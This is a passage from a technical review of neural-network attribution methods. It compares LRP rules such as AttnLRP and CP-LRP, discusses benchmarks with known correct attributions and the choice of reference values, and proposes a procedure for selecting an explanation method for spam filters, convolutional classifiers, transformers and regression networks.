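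| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger gap. On IMDB, the two rules correlate almost equally with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP has the larger gap. AttnLRP did better on IMDB reviews when the model was LLaMa 2-7b, so the ranking of the two rules can change with the network.

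The paper attributes much of the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule. When several logits are large but similar, removing a token can have a large effect that a first-order expansion misses. Switching individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers, several of which had flatter attention. But the switch also sends all of the relevance, rather than half, to the values, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the product rule.

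Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. Its gap on IMDB is less than half that of either LRP method. A long review usually contains several words that express the same opinion, so removing just one changes little. Masking can also redirect attention. In the example head, masking the second token sends all the attention to the first and raises the output from 0.73 to 1, so leave-one-out gives the second token a score of −0.27, while CP-LRP and AttnLRP both give it zero.

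### Rules for every operation

Software that applies LRP to transformers usually needs adapting for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by giving a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. Their method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in the computations of 15 models. It takes its softmax and matrix-product rules from AttnLRP. On questions with marked answers, the token it scored highest was in the answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large.

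DynamicLRP shows that LRP can run on almost any network, but it makes the choice of rules look even more pragmatic. For an addition $a + b$, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between $a$ and $b$ in proportion to their absolute values. This is the division in Bach and colleagues' counterexample, where an input that lowered the output is credited with raising it. A Taylor expansion around zero would give $a$ and $b$ themselves as the relevances.

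Attribution work on language models has also moved from input tokens to internal components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a paper on component attribution, cites both AttnLRP and RelP. RelP uses relevance patching to find circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. The softmax ambiguity matters more for component attribution, because a constant that cancels before it reaches the tokens can still change the scores of the keys.

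### What selected the rules

Taylor expansion alone did not determine these rules. It allows a product's relevance to be split equally or all the relevance to go to the values, and it allows both a softmax rule that works and one that produces scores of $10^{15}$. The layer normalisation rule came two years before its derivation, which used a reference point that avoided the loss of relevance.

Conservation did more than Taylor expansion to determine the rules, since it fixed the normalisation rule and the factor of one half in the product rule. But it did not determine everything. CP-LRP conserves relevance in an attention head and AttnLRP does not, yet AttnLRP scores better on LLaMa and Mixtral. The case for AttnLRP there rests on numerical stability and perturbation tests, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The Taylor argument was still useful because it suggested giving relevance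 to queries and keys, which may be why AttnLRP does better on those models, but it does not show that the resulting rules are right.

One experiment could strengthen the case for the derivation. Suppose an attention head sends a fraction $\lambda$ of its relevance to the values and $1 - \lambda$ to the weights. Every $\lambda$ conserves relevance at the product. CP-LRP corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and AttnLRP to $\lambda = 0.5$. Researchers could vary $\lambda$ while keeping the softmax rule fixed, then vary the softmax rule while keeping $\lambda$ fixed. If 0.3 or 0.7 worked as well as 0.5 across many models, the derivation of the equal split would have no predictive value.

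A stronger test would use the approximation error, which should matter if the Taylor argument is right. Before computing any heatmaps, researchers would measure how well the first-order expansion of softmax predicts the effect of realistic changes to the logits in each head. They would then predict that AttnLRP's softmax rule beats CP-LRP's constant weights in heads where the error is small and loses where it is large. The layer-by-layer results on BERT hint at such a pattern, but researchers found it after the fact. If the prediction held on models not used to design the rules, and for an outcome such as the measured effect of changing a query or a key, researchers could use Taylor expansion to choose a rule before trying it.

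## Which method to use for a given network

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain predictions at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw scores, because methods use different scales. They counted it as a disagreement when two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

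The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient×input and integrated gradients. This is the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite for the low agreement between methods, but agreement varied widely with the data:

- For a network that predicted risk scores of criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several predictions.
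- For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Theory explains some of this. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad estimate a feature's weight, while gradient×input and integrated gradients estimate the weight times the feature's value, so their rankings can differ and both be correct. For the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (10, 1), the gradient ranks the second feature first because its weight is 2 and the other's is 1. Gradient×input ranks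 the second feature last because it contributes 2 to the output and the other contributes 10.

Few practitioners resolve disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient×input only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that a method was newer or had better theory (33%) and that its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Judging explanations by intuition is risky because a classifier may use features people don't expect, as the horse classifier did when it relied on a copyright tag.

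Fourteen participants had met the problem in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method; 36% had no way to resolve it; and 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is therefore 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree. This does not help with an existing network, and two methods can also agree because they share a fault.

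### Problems with known answers

Artificial problems offer an independent check, because their designers can work out the correct attribution in advance. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built one from maps of sea surface temperature. Each artificial map had 458 grid points, with correlations copied from real observations. The target was a sum of one function per grid point:

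$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each function $C_i$ consisted of straight segments with random slopes. Because each term depends on only one grid point, the correct score for grid point $i$, relative to a map of zeros, is $C_i(x_i)$. The researchers trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps until it explained over 99% of the variance on new maps. They then correlated each method's heatmaps with the correct scores for 100,000 test maps.

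The average correlation was about 0.8 for gradient×input, LRP-0, integrated gradients and occlusion, and about zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad. In theory, LRP-0 matches gradient×input in a ReLU network, so their similar results were expected. The gradient's poor result was also expected, because it measures sensitivity rather than the contributions that the benchmark tests.

The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse than LRP-0. It gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction, as its formula implies. DTD gave similar heatmaps for positive predictions and none for negative ones. Mamalakis and colleagues had not expected the αβ-rule to highlight regions that lowered the output as if they had raised it. The rule did not do this when they applied it to a linear model, but one hidden layer is enough to reproduce the problem:

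$$f = [x_1 + x_2]^+ - 1.5\,[x_1 - x_2]^+$$

At (3, 1) the output is 1, and around this input $f = -0.5x_1 + 2.5x_2$. The correct scores relative to zero are therefore (−1.5, 2.5). The αβ-rule passes all the relevance to the first hidden neuron and then divides it 3 to 1 between the inputs. This gives scores of (0.75, 0.25), so most of the credit goes to $x_1$, which lowered the output.

This benchmark favours methods that compare the input with zero, because its correct answers are based on the same comparison. It also has no interactions between grid points, so it cannot help in choosing between integrated gradients and Shapley values.

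In a companion benchmark for convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to decide whether circles or squares cover more of an image. Relative to a blank image, pixels on circles count towards the answer "circles" and pixels on squares count against it, so a correct heatmap often contains both positive and negative scores. The faults they list in explanation methods include noisy gradients, lost signs and a failure to score inputs of zero.

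Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 equations, which describe three interacting variables whose future depends very sensitively on their present values. A small ReLU network learned to forecast all three a short time ahead, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate, without using the network, how each starting value affects the forecast.

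They accepted that no single attribution is correct and built three reference attributions from the equations. The first contains the derivatives of the forecast and corresponds to the gradient. The second multiplies these derivatives by the current state and corresponds to gradient×input and LRP. The third averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline and corresponds to integrated gradients and Shapley values.

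| Comparison at 500 states | Matching reference | Other references |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score sizes, without the αβ-rule | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Share of correct signs | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |

LRP-ε and γ-rule scores each correlated with gradient×input scores at 0.95, but scores from the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 correlated at only 0.68. The researchers used the αβ-rule in just one layer and LRP-ε in the rest. Theory had predicted a close match for LRP-ε and a weaker one for a rule that drops negative contributions, as this αβ-rule does.

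The high scores in the middle column show that the network has learned the derivatives, but they cannot show that the method's formula answers the user's question, because each reference uses that same formula with the true derivatives in place of the network's. The match was worst where the system is stable, although the network's forecasts were slightly better there. Errors grow slowly in stable regions, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives, and a faithful explanation of such a network should differ from the physics.

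### Choosing the output and the reference

Unlike a classifier, a regression network has no decision boundary to compare an output with. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* therefore argues that the user should specify a reference value when asking for an explanation. Suppose that two people bid 30 and 20 in an auction and a network correctly predicts the selling price, 30. The seller could ask why the price is 30 rather than 0, but if the reserve price is 25, a better question is why it is 30 rather than 25.

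| Explanation | Bid of 30 | Bid of 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, against 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley values, against 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First row, scaled to sum to 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule after restructuring | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The lower bid gets some credit against 0, because it would have raised money by itself, but none against 25, because it would not have met the reserve price. Scaling the first explanation hides this difference.

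Subtracting 25 from the output bias does not produce the second row with LRP, because LRP-0 leaves every score unchanged and the z⁺-rule shrinks them all by the same factor. The paper proposes either retraining a copy of the network to predict the difference from 25 or restructuring the network's last two layers. Restructuring caps the explained part of each hidden activation at a fixed amount, which removes most of the large activations that represent the general price level.

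In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid using hidden neurons for the sum of the bids (50) and their difference (10), each with a weight of ½. Restructuring keeps 5 of each activation, which gives the required total of 5 after weighting. The z⁺-rule then gives (4, 1), which is closer to the Shapley values than the result of scaling but not equal to them. On five small datasets, the error relative to Shapley values was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling, and 17% lower with retraining.

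Choosing a reference value still leaves a choice of reference input, which can change the explanation. Bids of (25, 25) and (0, 25) both lead to a price of 25, but using them as reference inputs gives Shapley values of (5, 0) and (7.5, −2.5), respectively. Higgs and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network that estimates global mean temperature from a map. The explanation for why the estimate was 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C highlighted the tropics and subtropics. When the researchers instead compared 2022 with pre-industrial conditions, the explanation highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.

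For a classifier, one can explain a single logit or the difference between two. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as moving from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". Take a linear classifier with two features and the logits of 7 for "rooster" and 4 for "hen" from the first section:

| Explained output | Feathers | Comb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rooster" logit | 5 | 2 | 7 |
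| "Hen" logit | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The feathers account for most of the "rooster" logit, but they don't help to separate a rooster from a hen. A feature that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can dominate the explanation of one logit, but it gets no relevance when we explain the difference between two logits.

With more than two classes, the user must also choose the rivals. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts either the mean or the maximum of the other logits. If a third class, "tractor", has a logit of −2, the mean is 1 and the maximum is 4, so the explanation covers a difference of 6 or 3. One can also explain the probability $p_c$, whose gradient is

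$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \, (\nabla y_c - \nabla y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Each rival then counts in proportion to its probability, and "tractor" hardly matters. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) sees the main value of the method it re-examined in this weighting.

### A selection procedure

Although every attribution rests on assumptions, we can still rule out many methods for a particular network. The procedure proposed below combines tests from several papers, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

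1. **State the question.** Name the output and the reference, and decide whether to divide up the output or predict the effect of a change. To predict a change, make the change and record the output.
2. **Check the input domains and layer types.** Note the range of the inputs, the signs of the biases and any operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. Merge batch normalisation layers with their neighbours.
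3. **Exclude rules whose conditions fail.**
4. **Swap the class.** Explain two outputs for the same input and compare the heatmaps. Choose an input for which the evidence should differ, such as a photograph of two animals.
5. **Compute the singular-value ratio of the propagation matrices.**
6. **Test the sensitivity to the root point.** Repeat the explanation with other admissible root points and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

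The fifth step works because, for a fixed input, an LRP rule is linear in the relevance it receives. The whole backward pass from a hidden layer to the input therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix $M$. The singular values of $M$ measure how strongly it stretches different directions. If the second-largest is tiny compared with the largest, almost any starting relevance leads to the same pattern, up to its sign and scale. Standard iterative algorithms can estimate this ratio without storing $M$.

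The ratio can mislead if used alone, as the two five-layer chains from the discussion of rank-one convergence show. The last column gives the size of the change in the heatmap when all the relevance starts at the other neuron, divided by the size of the original heatmap.

| Columns in every layer | Singular-value ratio | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.009 | 0.02 |
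| (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.03 | 2 |

Both ratios are close to zero, but only the non-negative chain loses the class information. Its remaining pattern depends mainly on the total relevance, which is the same for both neurons. The signed chain preserves the difference between the neurons but loses most other information. Swapping the class tests whether the heatmap changes, and the ratio indicates whether it can change in more than one way.

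The earlier example of the neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$ at (3, 1) illustrates the last step. Its scores are $(3 - c, \; c - 1)$ for the root point $(c, c)$. If every value of $c$ from 0 to 1.5 is reasonable, the first input always has the higher score, but the second input's score can have either sign. One should then report the ranking without claiming a sign for the second score. For inputs with more features, the measures of Krishna and colleagues are useful, such as the share of top features that two heatmaps have in common.

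### A shallow ReLU network with non-negative inputs

In a spam filter with one hidden layer whose inputs are word counts, zero is a natural reference because it means that a word is absent. The output is $f = \sum_j v_j h_j + b$, where $h_j$ are the hidden activations and $v_j$ their weights. Each hidden neuron has its own term in this sum, so LRP-0 divides the output correctly among the hidden neurons, apart from the bias. Their relevance needs no approximation, and the only remaining choice is the rule for redistributing it to the inputs.

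The proven guarantees for each rule depend on the network's biases. The z⁺-rule keeps its guarantee if no hidden bias is positive. LRP-0 conserves relevance if there are no hidden biases, and in that case, it compares the email with an empty one.

Even if a network has only one hidden layer, one has to measure whether the heatmap distinguishes the classes. If two hidden neurons have weights of (1, −1) and (1, −5), for example, the z⁺-rule sends all the relevance of both to the first word. Swapping the class being explained then cannot change the pattern if the classes differ only in how they use these two neurons, and the singular-value ratio is exactly zero.

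The user must decide how to treat words that count against spam. The z⁺-rule gives a word no relevance from a neuron that it inhibits. Most people who check a spam filter will want to see the negative evidence, so LRP-0 is the better choice, or exact Shapley values if the filter uses only a few words.

### A deep convolutional classifier

To explain why VGG-16 classified a photograph as "Persian cat" rather than "King Charles spaniel", the output to analyze is the difference between the two logits. The zᴮ-rule can be used in the first layer because pixel values have known limits, and the hidden activations are non-negative, as the z⁺-rule requires. However, trained networks often have positive biases, and the z⁺-rule's guarantee does not hold when they do.

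The class swap test rules out using the z⁺-rule in every layer, because Sixt and colleagues measured almost no difference between its heatmaps for these two classes. Using LRP-0 in every layer passes this test but produces noisy heatmaps in a network this deep. The remaining options are composites that use LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output and the γ-rule in layers closer to the input.

The singular-value ratio is worth computing separately for the relevance that starts in one cell of the last convolutional layer. If this ratio is close to zero and the class swap does not change the pattern within the cell, the upper layers cannot affect the detail there. The heatmap should then have the resolution of the convolutional grid.

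Little of this is proved for a particular trained network. The convergence theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so the class swap and the ratio are empirical measurements. The value of γ, the layer at which to change rules and the ratio that counts as too small are matters of judgement. One can at least repeat the explanation with γ at 0.1, 0.25 and 1 and discard any detail that appears at only one of these values. It would also help to train the same architecture on the images of circles and squares used by Mamalakis and colleagues and check whether the composite recovers the correct signs.

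### A transformer

For a language model, a clear question is why it gave one next word a higher logit than another. A token's embedding has no natural zero, so one also has to choose a reference to compare the prompt with, such as a mask token or the same prompt with one word changed. A changed word is easier to interpret because the model could really have received that prompt.

For a network with attention and layer normalisation, the layer types exclude more methods than the input domain does. The original DTD rules do not cover attention, and plain gradient×input provably fails at layer normalisation. This leaves CP-LRP and AttnLRP, of which only CP-LRP provably conserves relevance in an attention head.

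The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP depends partly on the question being asked. CP-LRP is suited to finding which tokens supplied the content the model used, and AttnLRP to finding why the model attended to them. Neither method did better on every model, so both also need to be tested on the model being explained.

For the class swap, one explains both candidate words and checks that the token scores differ. Because the shares in these rules can be negative, the theorem on non-negative matrices does not apply, and the singular-value ratio is again only a measurement. To test the root point, one can change the split between attention weights and values, and add a constant to the attention logits before applying the softmax rule. One can also replace the 20 highest-scoring tokens one at a time and record the change in the logit difference, which takes 20 runs of the model even for a prompt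 of several thousand tokens.

### A regression network with correlated inputs

Suppose a network predicts a temperature of 30 °C for tomorrow from standardised weather measurements, and a forecaster wants to know why it did not predict 25 °C. Standardised inputs can be negative, so the z⁺-rule's guarantee does not hold at the input. Higgs and colleagues advise against the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 when the target can have either sign, because it discards opposing evidence. LRP-0 compares the input with zero, which after standardisation means an average day. If the network predicts 18 °C for an average day, LRP-0 explains why it predicted 30 °C rather than 18 °C, but the forecaster wants a comparison with 25 °C.

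Integrated gradients and Shapley values can both use as their reference a day for which the network predicted 25 °C. Their scores then provably sum to 5 °C. Many days will qualify, so it makes sense to explain the prediction against a sample of them and record how much the scores vary. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* considers averaging over such references and notes that this reduces the bias from a single choice but does not remove it.

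A network with one output has no classes to swap, so the forecaster can instead change the reference from 25 °C to 0 °C and check that the heatmap changes by more than a scale factor. The singular-value ratio is relevant only if LRP is still a candidate.

Correlated inputs are also a problem, because Shapley values with independent replacement combine measurements that never occur together, such as humidity from one day and rainfall from another. The path used by integrated gradients can also pass through impossible weather. Higgs and colleagues recommend grouping correlated inputs and taking baselines from realistic states. They note that nobody has yet measured how much unrealistic combinations distort explanations of realistic Earth system models.

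Two thermometers that always show the same value illustrate why grouping helps. A network that predicts the average of the two readings and a network that copies the first reading make the same predictions on all available data. If the readings rise from 25 to 30, the scores are (2.5, 2.5) for the averaging network and (5, 0) for the copying network, but the group's score is 5 for both.

The forecaster has to judge which days to use as references and which inputs to group. If an input only helps the network cancel noise in another, as suppressor variables do, someone must also decide whether to give it its own score. Grouping the two inputs avoids that decision, but the explanation then can't show what would happen if only one instrument failed.
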